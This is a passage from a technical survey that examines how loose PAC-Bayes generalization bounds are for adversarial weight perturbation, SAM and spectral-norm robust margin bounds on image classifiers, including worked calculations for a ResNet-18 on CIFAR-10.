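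AWP's relative limits avoid this problem. Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 lets AWP shift the first layer ten times as far and the second a tenth as far. Each shift $(v_1,v_2)$ of the old network then has a counterpart $(10v_1,v_2/10)$ in the new one that yields the same function, so the worst robust loss within the limits is the same for both networks. Stutz and colleagues define their sharpness measures with relative limits too, and point out that the rescaling objection does not take such limits into account. The objection does apply to the original form of SAM, which uses a fixed radius.

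Setting limits relative to the size of each whole layer does not cover every rescaling. In a ReLU network, multiplying the incoming weights of a single hidden unit by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the predictions unchanged. But the norm of the incoming layer may rise enormously, and AWP may then shift all the other units in that layer much further, which is enough to make a flat network look sharp. Multiplying the last layer by 10 also doesn't change which class scores highest, so the 0-1 loss is unaffected, but it makes the network more confident and changes the cross-entropy and its sharpness. Cheng and colleagues add that rescaling is only one of many ways in which different weights can represent the same function, so a measure unaffected by rescaling can still be a poor one.

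The complexity term also changes under rescaling. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, show this for a network with a single hidden unit, $w_2\max(w_1x,0)$, a fixed Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\sigma$, and noise proportional to each weight. Multiplying $w_1$ by $\lambda$ and dividing $w_2$ by $\lambda$ does not change the function, and the expected sharpness also stays the same because the noise scales with the weights. But the prior stays fixed, so for large $\lambda$ the KL divergence grows like $\lambda^2w_1^2/\sigma^2$. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) gets a scale-invariant bound by assuming that the prior scales with the posterior. Wu and colleagues' choice of $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$ similarly scales the prior with the overall size of the weights. This keeps their complexity term constant, but it also makes the prior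 depend on the learned weights, which PAC-Bayes does not allow.

Rouchouse and colleagues found a way to rescale a network's weights after training without invalidating the PAC-Bayes bound. They prove the bound for a representation of the network that is the same for all rescaled versions of the weights. The KL divergence in that representation is hard to compute, but it is never larger than the ordinary KL divergence for any rescaling of the prior and posterior. They can therefore search after training for the rescaling that gives the smallest ordinary divergence. For small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the search typically cut the KL divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, which brought some vacuous bounds below 100 per cent.

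## How loose the bound is for a real network

The PreAct ResNet-18 with the 41-point gap is a good test case for both theorems. It was trained on 50,000 images, and the main AWP experiments limited the shift to $\gamma=0.005$ of each layer's norm. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 11,173,962 parameters for a plain ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10. The PreAct version has the same convolutions and differs by only a few thousand parameters in its normalization layers, so the number of weights, $d$, is about 11.17 million.

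### The size of the complexity terms

If the Gaussian noise is to be as long as AWP's largest shift, the KL divergence in Wu and colleagues' version of the bound is $d/2\gamma^2$. The complexity term is then

$$4\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\gamma^2 n}}=4\sqrt{\frac{11{,}170{,}000}{2\times 0.005^2\times 50{,}000}}\approx 8{,}500.$$

This term is only one part of a bound on an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. The factor of 4 explains some of the term's size, but it would still be about 1,500 with the textbook constants.

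The SAM theorem, which tunes the variance of the prior, gives a far tighter bound. At a radius of 0.005 times the weight norm, its complexity term is 49. The term would be 24 without the last step of the proof, in which Foret and colleagues use a factor of four to absorb a $1/\sqrt n$ of only 0.004.

The table gives the complexity terms for several lengths of the noise (or, for SAM, several radii), as multiples of the weight norm.

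| Relative length | Equal variances, Wu and colleagues | Equal variances, textbook constants | Tuned prior, Foret and colleagues | Tuned prior, before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 49 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 12 | 17 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 42 | 7.5 | 12 | 6.2 |
| 7.4 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Tuning the prior helps a lot when the noise is small, but hardly helps once the noise vector is several times longer than the weight vector, because $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x$ for small $x$ and the two formulas become nearly the same.

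Converting the KL divergence to bits, by dividing it by $\ln 2$, also shows how bad 8,500 is. The result is roughly the amount of information needed to specify the trained weights to the precision of the noise, given the prior. With equal variances this is about 320 billion bits, while the same weights saved as ordinary 32-bit numbers take up 360 million bits.

The complexity term in the bound that counts classifiers depends on the number of possible networks. A computer stores each weight as one of at most $2^{32}$ values, so there are at most $2^{32d}$ networks, and the term is $\sqrt{32\,d\ln 2/(2n)}$, or about 50. This bound involves neither a prior nor sharpness, and it applies directly to the deployed network. It is also vacuous, but its complexity term is about 170 times smaller than the one offered in support of AWP and practically equal to the one in the SAM theorem as printed.

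### Why the printed formula looks harmless

With AWP's 0.005 as $\alpha$, Wu and colleagues' printed expression gave a reasonable-looking 0.19, and the corrected one gave 2.5. Neither value applies to noise of AWP's size, because $\alpha$ sets the size of the noise on each weight, not the length of the whole shift. With 11.17 million weights, noise at $\alpha=0.005$ has a total length of $0.005\sqrt d$ times the norm of the weights, or about 17 times that norm. The noise on a typical weight would be about 17 times the weight's own size and would destroy most of what the network had learned. To match AWP, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.0000015.

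### How much noise the bounds would need

Foret and colleagues' own proof contains a remark from which one can work out when the SAM bound might say something. They observe that the right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever

$$\|w\|^2>r^2\big(e^{4n/d}-1\big),$$

which is why the proof can ignore very large weights. For this network, however, $e^{4n/d}-1$ is only 0.018, and "large" means any weight vector longer than 0.13 times the radius. Turned round, the radius has to be at least 7.4 times the weight norm, which is roughly 1,500 times what AWP uses. With SAM's default radius of 0.05, the weight vector of a network this size would have to be shorter than 0.007. (The remark relies on the version without the extra factor of four. The theorem as printed needs a radius of 14.9 times the weight norm.)

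Even this is too generous, because it leaves out the maximum training error in the ball. A ball around $w$ with a radius greater than $\|w\|$ contains a neighborhood of the origin. Shrinking the layers of a ReLU network in the right proportions does not change which class scores highest, so the ball contains a scaled-down copy of every classifier that the architecture can represent. Networks like this can memorize arbitrary labels, so one of those classifiers has memorized wrong labels for the entire training set. The maximum training error in the ball is therefore 1 or very close to it. For radii up to $\|w\|$, the complexity term is at least 6.2. The SAM theorem is therefore vacuous for this network at every radius.

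The version that averages over noise can get below 1, but it then guarantees only that a more or less random classifier has an error below 100 per cent. Noise several times as long as the weight vector leaves a network that misclassifies about 90 per cent or more of CIFAR-10. For the bound to be below 1, the complexity term can then be at most 0.1, and even with the textbook constants this requires noise about 75 times as long as the weight vector.

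More data would tighten the bounds in principle. At AWP's radius, the better form of the SAM complexity term falls below 1 at about 30 million images, and Wu and colleagues' term does so at about 3.6 trillion.

The complexity term is also so large that the bound is no use for choosing $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.02 cuts Wu and colleagues' term by about 6,300, while the training error under noise can rise by at most 1, so according to the bound a larger $\gamma$ is always better. In their experiments, AWP clearly improved test robustness for $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02 the loss surface was flattest and the gap between training and test robustness was smallest, but both had fallen.

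### Random noise and the worst direction

So far the calculation has matched the noise to AWP only by length. But AWP also chooses its direction to raise the adversarial loss as much as possible. Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters by perturbing the weights of an adversarially trained network. Random shifts clearly raised the adversarial loss only when they were as long as the weights themselves. AWP's shift raised it much more at 0.005 times that length.

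They then trained networks with random shifts in place of adversarial ones, at sizes from 0.0001 to 2. The loss surface became flatter only from 0.6 upward, and only at a size of 1 was it about as flat as AWP made it with 0.005. Test robustness hardly improved for sizes up to 0.3. It got worse from 0.6, because shifts that large made the network hard to train and its robustness on the training images dropped. At 0.6 the complexity term is still about 70, or 8.6 in the most favourable column of the table, so random noise starts to harm the network at sizes well below what the theorem requires.

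When the random noise is as small as AWP's perturbation, the average rise in loss that appears in the theorem is already close to zero in a network trained without AWP, so AWP has almost nothing to reduce. The complexity term must then cover the entire 41-point gap, and that term is the same with and without AWP.

Stutz and colleagues compared random and worst-case weight changes in their own adversarially trained ResNet-18. Random changes of up to half of each layer's norm raised the robust cross-entropy on test images by 1.21 on average. The worst change they could find within 0.00075 of each layer's norm, a limit about 670 times smaller, raised it by 6.48. For the network trained with AWP, the increases were 0.35 and 2.68. By this measure, AWP reduced worst-case sharpness, even though the plots along adversarial directions looked sharp.

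A toy Hessian shows how the two kinds of perturbation can differ so much. Take 11.17 million weights whose vector has length 10, at a minimum of the loss. Let the loss have curvature 2,000 in one direction and 0.05 in all the others. (The largest eigenvalue that Stutz and colleagues measured was 1,990.) A shift of relative size 0.005 has length 0.05. If it points in the steep direction, the loss rises by

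$$\tfrac12\times0.05^2\times2{,}000=2.5.$$

A random shift of the same length has only about $1/\sqrt d$, or 1/3,300, of its length in that direction. Its effect on the loss depends on the average curvature, which is 0.05, and it raises the loss by 0.00006. To raise the loss by 2.5, a random shift has to have length 10, the same as the whole weight vector. That is 200 times the length AWP needs, and this factor is the square root of the ratio of the largest curvature to the average one.

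The steep direction contributes 2,000 to a trace of about 560,000. Flattening it completely would reduce worst-case sharpness by a factor of 40,000 but expected sharpness by less than half a per cent. In the toy example, a method could therefore fully achieve the aim of AWP and leave expected sharpness, the quantity in the theorem, almost unchanged.

Real networks differ somewhat from the toy model. AWP also lowered Stutz and colleagues' average measure, perhaps because the steepest direction differs from batch to batch and AWP flattens many of them. A single quadratic also doesn't fit all the measurements. To match Stutz and colleagues' two figures, its largest curvature would have to be 2.4 million times the average, compared with 40,000 times in the toy model. They measured on test images, where the trained weights are not at a minimum, so the slope of the loss adds to the effect of small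 adversarial shifts.

### A limit that a better proof cannot remove

The discussion so far concerns two particular theorems, and a better proof might give smaller numbers. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, identified a setting in which a better proof would not help. The inputs have $p$ independent Gaussian coordinates, and the label follows a multi-index model, which means it depends on only a few directions in the input space, plus a little noise. The learner is a two-layer network with ReLU or a similar activation and more hidden units than training examples. It uses the squared loss and about $p$ training examples. Vardhan and colleagues consider only weights that fit the training data exactly, and they measure sharpness by the Hessian trace.

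For ReLU networks, the smallest trace of an exact fit is $\sqrt p$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Some exact fits have hidden units nearly orthogonal to the directions that matter, and predict new labels badly. Rescaling their layers can reduce their trace to about $\sqrt{pn}$, but no lower. A bound that covers every exact fit up to a given trace must therefore be vacuous once that trace reaches $\sqrt{pn}$, because it then covers these networks too.

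This failure differs from the 8,500 because equally flat networks with a large gap do exist. The 8,500 comes from a loose proof, and the true gap might be small for every network as flat as the one in question.

The same work also gives conditions under which flat fits generalize. Suppose the label is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, a small network can represent it almost exactly, and the label noise is very low. Then every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes. Vardhan and colleagues know of no algorithm, including SAM, that is guaranteed to find such a fit in general. In their experiments, the flattest fits generalized well on sums of five such functions with every activation they tried. The connection between flatness and generalization was weak with ReLU and a label that depended on a single direction. It disappeared when the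 label depended on 50 of 100 directions, which the theory does not cover.

They also explain why their result does not contradict *Flat Minima and Generalization*, which includes convex examples whose flattest solutions overfit. Those examples use inputs of zeros and ones and specially constructed loss functions, and the proof relies on coincidences that almost never occur with Gaussian inputs. Whether the flattest solutions generalize therefore depends on the data, which a measure of flatness alone cannot capture.

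None of this gives a threshold for the ResNet-18. That network is deep, classifies images under attack, and still misclassifies 16 per cent of its attacked training images, so it does not fit them exactly. AWP's relative limits also correspond to a scaled trace rather than the plain one. The result is still relevant to the form of Wu and colleagues' conclusion, which treats the complexity term as a constant and assumes that flatness alone limits the gap.

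### What a vacuous bound can justify

Their conclusion has the form

$$\text{gap}\le\text{sharpness}+C.$$

If $C$ is 1 or more, the bound holds trivially, because no gap can be larger than 1. It would still hold if sharpness were replaced with any other nonnegative quantity, such as the fraction of weights that are below zero. A training method that reduced this fraction would "control the bound" in the same sense as AWP does, but that would not explain why the method worked.

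The possible improvement from AWP is also tiny. Sharpness measured in 0-1 loss is at most 1, so removing it altogether would lower a bound of about 8,500 by at most 1. Lowering a bound on the gap from 0.5 to 0.3 rules out gaps that were possible before, but lowering it from 8,500 to 8,499 rules out none, because the gap in 0-1 loss cannot exceed 1. Lower sharpness may well go with a smaller gap, but the inequality is no reason to think so.

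A bound with absurd values can still rank networks correctly if it is loose by about the same amount for each. Neyshabur and colleagues took this view from the start, calling the capacity measures they compared a "very crude yardstick", good enough for trends but not for quantities. They also chose not to search for the noise level that gives the lowest bound, because they thought the formula combines sharpness and KL divergence too loosely for the answer to mean much. On this view, the theorem is a source of ideas about what to measure.

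I think that is the best argument for the bound, but it is quite limited, because the order depends on the choice of noise, which the theorem does not specify.

If every network gets the same absolute noise, the bound ranks them almost entirely by weight norm. With noise the size of AWP's perturbation, a 0.012 per cent difference in norm outweighs any possible difference in sharpness. If the noise is proportional to the norm, the complexity terms are equal and the ranking depends only on sharpness, but at AWP's size the expected sharpness is close to zero even for networks trained without AWP. If the noise is chosen to minimise the bound, it is so large that every network is reduced to guessing and all get the same bound. A useful ranking therefore needs noise larger than AWP's, or a maximum in place of the average, chosen for reasons outside the bound. Only experiments can show whether that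 ranking is correct.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on ordinary training partly support the reply. Within a single architecture, the weight norm and sharpness, measured as the rise in loss under large noise, together usually ranked models correctly. When they pooled models from four architectures, the two measures gave the wrong order 29.9 per cent of the time. Replacing the weight norm with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images reduced this to 2.1 per cent. The weaker measure was therefore the weight norm, which enters the bound through the Gaussian prior. Sharpness worked better, but it was measured with noise a hundred times AWP's limit.

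## Bounds built from the norms of the layers

The bounds for AWP and SAM contain a measurable quantity, the rise in training loss when the weights are perturbed. Another family of PAC-Bayes bounds instead uses a limit on how much weight noise can change the output of any network with given layer norms. These bounds hold for the fixed, deployed network, and they don't need Foret and colleagues' assumption that noise never lowers the test error.

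### Choosing the noise to fit the margin

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) developed this approach for ordinary training. It starts from the margin, which is the score a network gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. For a threshold $\mu$, the margin loss $\hat L_\mu(w)$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of $\mu$ or less. This loss counts both wrong answers and correct answers with small margins.

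Suppose that noise $\nu$ on the weights changes every class score by less than $\mu/4$, on every possible input, with probability at least one half. A margin is a difference of two scores, so it then changes by less than $\mu/2$. Any new example that the fixed network gets wrong has a margin below $\mu/2$ in the noisy network. Any training example with a margin below $\mu/2$ in the noisy network has one below $\mu$ in the fixed network. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy networks at threshold $\mu/2$ therefore gives a bound for the fixed weights:

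$$L(w)\le\hat L_\mu(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{KL(w+\nu\,\|\,P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

The proof discards the draws of noise that change the scores too much, which at most doubles the KL divergence and adds 2 to it. Expected sharpness no longer appears in the formula, but the noise must satisfy a condition that also covers unseen inputs.

Layer norms make it possible to check that condition. The spectral norm $\|W_l\|_2$ of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm $\|W_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With two layers and no activation function, noise $U_1$ and $U_2$ changes the product $W_2W_1$ by $W_2U_1+U_2W_1$, plus a small remainder $U_2U_1$. The first two parts stretch an input by at most

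$$\|W_1\|_2\|W_2\|_2\left(\frac{\|U_1\|_2}{\|W_1\|_2}+\frac{\|U_2\|_2}{\|W_2\|_2}\right).$$

ReLU units never enlarge a difference between two signals, so the same pattern holds for a network of $D$ layers. If no input is longer than $B$, and the noise on each layer is at most $1/D$ of that layer's spectral norm, then

$$\|f_{w+\nu}(x)-f_w(x)\|\le eB\prod_{l=1}^D\|W_l\|_2\ \sum_{l=1}^D\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2},$$

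where $e\approx2.72$ covers the remainders.

Only the noise level $\sigma$ is still open. In a network with at most $h$ units per layer, Gaussian noise has a spectral norm below $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Dh)}$ in every layer at once, with probability at least one half. Neyshabur and colleagues insert this into the inequality and choose $\sigma$ so that the scores change by no more than $\mu/4$. With a matching Gaussian prior, the KL divergence is again $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$. The choice of $\sigma$ depends on the trained norms, so they fix a grid of values in advance, which costs only a logarithm. The bound is

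$$L(w)\le\hat L_\mu(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2D^2h\ln(Dh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(Dn/\delta)}{\mu^2n}}\right),\qquad \Phi(w)=\prod_{l=1}^D\|W_l\|_2^2\ \sum_{l=1}^D\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}.$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor, and $\Phi$ is the spectral complexity.

This bound avoids the rescaling objection for whole layers, because scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor leaves $\Phi$ unchanged. Shrinking all $D$ layers by 10 per cent multiplies both $\sqrt\Phi$ and the margins by $0.9^D$. The main part of the bound depends on $\sqrt\Phi/\mu$, so it does not change if $\mu$ shrinks by the same factor.

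The bound's weakness is the product of the spectral norms, because nineteen layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, can stretch an input by a factor of $2^{19}$, or 524,288. Even if the product were no larger than $\mu/B$, the bound would beat one based on the number of weights only when $\|W_l\|_F^2/\|W_l\|_2^2$ is well below $h/D$. This ratio is about $h/4$ for a large square matrix of independent random entries, so with more than four layers the trained weights must have some structure that random weights lack. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge this.

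### The worst input moves with the weights

The basic PAC-Bayes theorem applies unchanged to the robust loss, but the step from noisy networks to the fixed network does not. That step compares two networks on the same input, whereas under attack each network has its own worst input.

A small example shows how badly the comparison can fail. Let the original input be 0 and $\epsilon=1$, and let the network give the correct class the score $5x'+2-|x'|+ax'$ and the other class the score $5x'$. The margin at $x'$ is $2-|x'|+ax'$, so the worst input is $-1$ if $a=0.001$ and $+1$ if $a=-0.001$. Changing the weight $a$ from $0.001$ to $-0.001$ therefore moves both scores at the worst input by about 10, because the worst input jumps from one end of the allowed range to the other.

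Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, handled this by limiting how far the attack can move. They began with the fast gradient method (FGM), which shifts the input by exactly $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For smooth activation functions, weight noise changes this gradient by an amount that the layer norms control. But FGM uses only the gradient's direction. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the gradients before and after the noise, and the longer of them has length at least $\kappa$, then

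$$\left\|\epsilon\frac{z_1}{\|z_1\|}-\epsilon\frac{z_2}{\|z_2\|}\right\|\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\kappa}\,\|z_1-z_2\|.$$

A short gradient can reverse direction after a very small change, which is why $\kappa$ is in the denominator. Their theorem assumes that the input gradient is at least $\kappa$ long for every label and at every point within $\epsilon$ of a possible input. The spectral complexity then acquires the factor

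$$\left(1+\frac\epsilon\kappa\Big(\prod_{l=1}^D\|W_l\|_2\Big)\sum_{l=1}^D\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_2\right)^{2}.$$

As $\kappa$ goes to zero, this factor goes to infinity. Two attacks are never more than $2\epsilon$ apart, but that doesn't keep the bound finite, because the proof has to bring the change in the scores below $\mu/4$ by making the noise smaller, and a jump of $2\epsilon$ doesn't get smaller with the noise.

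The assumption is hard to defend for a trained classifier. When a network classifies an image correctly with near certainty, the cross-entropy is close to zero and hardly changes when the image changes slightly, so the gradient is very short. Fitting the training images well therefore tends to lower $\kappa$ and raise the bound. Farnia and colleagues support the assumption with a plot of gradient lengths for an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) whose spectral norms they had limited during training. The plot covers only training images, but the theorem also requires the assumption to hold at every nearby point and for wrong labels.

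They proved separate bounds for FGM, for PGD and for a third attack. The PGD bound contains a geometric series with one term per attack step. The ratio of the series is $2\alpha/\kappa$ times an upper limit on how fast the input gradient can vary, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With the 15 steps and the step size from their CIFAR-10 experiments, the series sums to nearly 300 billion even if that limit is only ten times $\kappa$. The theorems also exclude ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous.

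### A bound on the robust margin

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) found that the proof needs only the robust margin, which is the smallest margin over all inputs within $\epsilon$ of the original. It does not need to control the scores under attack. In the example above, the robust margin is 0.999 both before and after the attacker changes sides.

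Their key lemma applies to any single number $g_w(x)$ that depends on the weights and the input, such as the difference between two class scores. If changing the weights from $w$ to $w'$ changes $g$ by at most $A\|x\|$ at every input $x$, then the minimum of $g$ over all inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x$ changes by at most $A(\|x\|+\epsilon)$.

For the proof, let $x^\circ$ be the worst input for the new weights $w'$. It lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the minimum for the old weights cannot be higher than $g_w(x^\circ)$. Hence

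$$\min_{x'}g_w(x')-\min_{x'}g_{w'}(x')\le g_w(x^\circ)-g_{w'}(x^\circ)\le A\|x^\circ\|\le A(\|x\|+\epsilon).$$

Swapping $w$ and $w'$ gives the same bound in the other direction. The middle expression compares the two sets of weights on the same input, so the bound does not depend on the distance between the two worst inputs.

For a linear classifier one can check the lemma by hand. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$. The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points straight against the weights, so the robust margin is

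$$y\langle w,x\rangle-\epsilon\|w\|.$$

Changing the weights by $u$ changes the ordinary margin by $y\langle u,x\rangle$, which is at most $\|u\|\|x\|$ in size. It changes the robust margin by

$$y\langle u,x\rangle-\epsilon\big(\|w+u\|-\|w\|\big).$$

By the triangle inequality, the difference of norms is at most $\|u\|$, so the total is at most $\|u\|(\|x\|+\epsilon)$, as the lemma requires.

Take a single input $x=3$ with label $+1$, $\epsilon=1$ and $w=0.01$. The worst input is 2, and the robust margin is 0.02. Changing the weight by $-0.02$, to $-0.01$, moves the worst input to 4 and the robust margin to $-0.04$. The worst input has moved by the full $2\epsilon$, but the robust margin has changed by only 0.06, which is within the lemma's bound of 0.08. If the weight and its change were both a hundred times smaller, the change in the robust margin would be too, but the worst input would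 still move by 2.

The rest of the proof follows the ordinary one with $B+\epsilon$ in place of $B$. For ReLU networks and attacks of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$, Xiao and colleagues obtain

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w)\le\hat L_{\text{rob},\mu}(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2D^2h\ln(Dh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(Dn/\delta)}{\mu^2n}}\right),$$

where $\hat L_{\text{rob},\mu}$ is the fraction of training examples with a robust margin of $\mu$ or less. The theorem needs no minimum gradient, and because it concerns the true worst input, it covers every attack within the allowed distance. In return, the right-hand side also needs the true robust margins on the training images, and PGD can only overestimate those.

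If the attacker may change each of $p$ input values by up to $\epsilon$, the theorem also measures $B$ by the largest single value and multiplies $B+\epsilon$ by $\sqrt p$. Some dependence on $p$ is expected. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) uses a different measure of capacity and limits the product of the spectral norms. It proves that this capacity grows at least like the square root of the input dimension under attack, but only logarithmically without an attack. For real images the attack makes little difference, because the length of an unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so its length is at most 55.4. An attack with $\epsilon=8/255$ raises that limit to 57.2, so its explicit effect on the complexity term is about 3 per cent.

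### Spectral complexity and the size of the gap

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the bounds for 19-layer convolutional networks (VGG-19) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary gap | Ordinary bound | Robust gap | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
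| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

Every bound in the table is vacuous. The robust bound for CIFAR-10 is about seven million times as large as Wu and colleagues' bound for a ResNet-18, which is 8,500. Xiao and colleagues name the size of norm-based bounds as their main limitation and say it is an open problem for ordinary training too.

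Earlier robust bounds contained extra factors that ordinary bounds lack, so those factors seemed like they might explain the larger generalization gap. The new bound has no such factors, and the paper argues that the gap probably comes from the trained weights, which have a larger spectral complexity relative to the margin after adversarial training.

The first half of this argument is sound. The factor with $\kappa$ came from a method of proof, so it can't explain anything about trained networks. The evidence for the second half is thin. The adversarially trained network has both the larger bound and the larger gap in each row of the table, but there are only three rows. Comparisons across the rows are less favourable. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network has nearly six times the bound of the robust CIFAR-10 network but less than half the gap. Adversarial training multiplied the gap by 8.6 and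 the bound by 2.4 on MNIST, but the gap by 3.3 and the bound by 49 on CIFAR-100.

The table also doesn't separate norms from margins, and either could have raised the bound. Because the spectral norms of all the layers are multiplied together, an increase of only about 22 per cent in each of 19 norms would produce the 45-fold rise on CIFAR-10. The standard and adversarial networks used training settings from two different code repositories, so some of the increase may come from those settings rather than the attacks.

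An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), is better designed to answer this question. It covers 88 trained models and also measures the robust gap of ordinarily trained networks and the ordinary gap of adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained weights should generalize worse on unaltered images too if larger norms are the cause, while the robust gap should be large even with ordinary weights if the attack itself is the cause.

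*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) used random labels as a harder test. It compared four complexity measures, some based on norms and some on flatness, across networks adversarially trained on true or random labels. For three of the four, lower complexity did not reliably go with a smaller robust gap, and networks trained on random labels could score as less complex than those trained on true ones.

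### Extensions to other architectures

The lemma does not depend on the kind of network, so any ordinary bound from this type of perturbation argument has a robust version. Xiao and colleagues gave one for a simplified residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Each spectral norm in the product then becomes $\|W_l\|_2+1$. With 18 layers of spectral norm 1, the product is $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, compared with 1 for a plain network, so keeping the norms near 1 is no longer enough to avoid exponential growth with depth.

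Several groups have since extended the method. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, apply it to networks that classify graphs, where the bound also depends on the spectral norm of the matrix that spreads information between nodes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) bounds the robust error on the worst class instead of the average, using the spectral norm of the matrix that records which classes the network confuses. *S2O* allows the noise on different weights to be correlated.

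Another line of work changes the shape of the noise. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all these proofs use equal noise on every weight, although trained networks are much more sensitive in some directions than in others. They give less noise to the sensitive directions and choose the amounts that minimize the KL divergence. Their bounds cover fully connected, residual and convolutional networks in ordinary training. For transformers, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) derives a bound from the singular values of the trained weights without using PAC-Bayes.

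In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) combined unequal noise with the robust margin. The attacker may change each node's features by up to $\epsilon$ and rewire the graph in any way, and $B$ again becomes $B+\epsilon$. The rewiring adds nothing to the bound, because the normalized matrix of connections never has a spectral norm above 1. Their main improvement replaces the factor $h\ln(Dh)$ with the number of classes $K$, on the grounds that noise can affect only $K$ output scores.

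That step looks doubtful. The lemma treats the change in the output as exactly linear in the noise, which is true only to first order. The $K$ directions that matter also differ from graph to graph, while the margin argument needs a single noise distribution that works for all graphs. Even if the improvement held for image classifiers, it would lower the bound by a factor of only about 22 for a network with 19 layers, 512 units per layer and ten classes, which would still leave the CIFAR-10 value above two billion.

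### Smaller norms or a flatter loss

The practical advice from these bounds is to keep the layer norms small relative to the robust margins. Farnia and colleagues did this in 2018 with spectral normalization, which scales a layer down whenever its spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks of limited Euclidean length, accuracy under attack rose from 50 to 62 per cent on test images and fell from 99 to 92 per cent on training images, so the gap shrank from 49 points to 30. A ResNet gained less, from 49 to 55 per cent on test images. With ordinary training, spectral normalization left the AlexNet's test accuracy unchanged at 79 per cent.

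The bound was little help in deciding how strictly to limit the norms. For AlexNet under FGM and PGD, spectral normalization tightened the bound by a factor of about 100,000, far more than the gap changed. In theory, smaller norms are always better, but too strict a limit keeps the network from fitting the training data. Farnia and colleagues therefore chose the limit by testing four to six values on held-out images.

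These bounds give no direct reason to use AWP, because their complexity term depends on the trained network only through its norms and margins. Two networks with the same layer norms and the same robust margins on the training data get the same bound, even if the measured robust loss is flat around one and sharp around the other. Small norms relative to the margin guarantee some flatness, but the converse does not hold. AWP could still lower the bound as a side effect, by reducing the norms or raising the robust margins. However, its limits on the weight perturbations scale with each layer's norm, so they do not directly push the norms down.

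The proof uses norms because its condition on the noise covers every possible input, and norms apply to all inputs. The robust margins of a flatter network might tolerate more noise, which would allow a larger $\sigma$ and a smaller KL divergence. But measuring this tolerance on training images can't establish the condition for new ones, so it doesn't bring measured flatness back into the bound.

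Another obstacle is that the noise is tiny. If the CIFAR-10 value of $5.97\times10^{10}$ represents $4\sqrt{KL/n}$, the weight vector is about $4.7\times10^{12}$ times as long as $\sigma$. In a network with 20 million weights, the noise on a typical weight would then be about a billionth of the weight's size, well below the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers usually used to store weights. AWP's shift is about five million times as long as the whole noise vector. At this noise level, practically every trained network is flat, with or without AWP.

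## Bounds that use the curvature of the robust loss

Unlike the layer-norm bounds, the bound behind AWP depends on how flat the loss is around the trained weights, but it puts the same amount of noise on every weight, however much the loss depends on that weight. PAC-Bayes also allows a posterior with more noise in directions where the loss is flat and less where it is steep. To bring adversarial training closer to the bound, researchers have used correlated noise, a separate noise level for each weight, and the noise that training itself produces.

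### Correlated weight noise

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, start from the objection that it is unrealistic to treat the weights of a network as independent. They give the noise on every weight the same variance $\sigma^2$ but let it be correlated within a layer. Let $R_l$ be the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, with ones on its diagonal. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$ centred on zero, the KL divergence is

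$$KL=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12\sum_l\ln\det R_l.$$

The determinant is 1 for independent noise and smaller for correlated noise, so correlation raises the divergence.

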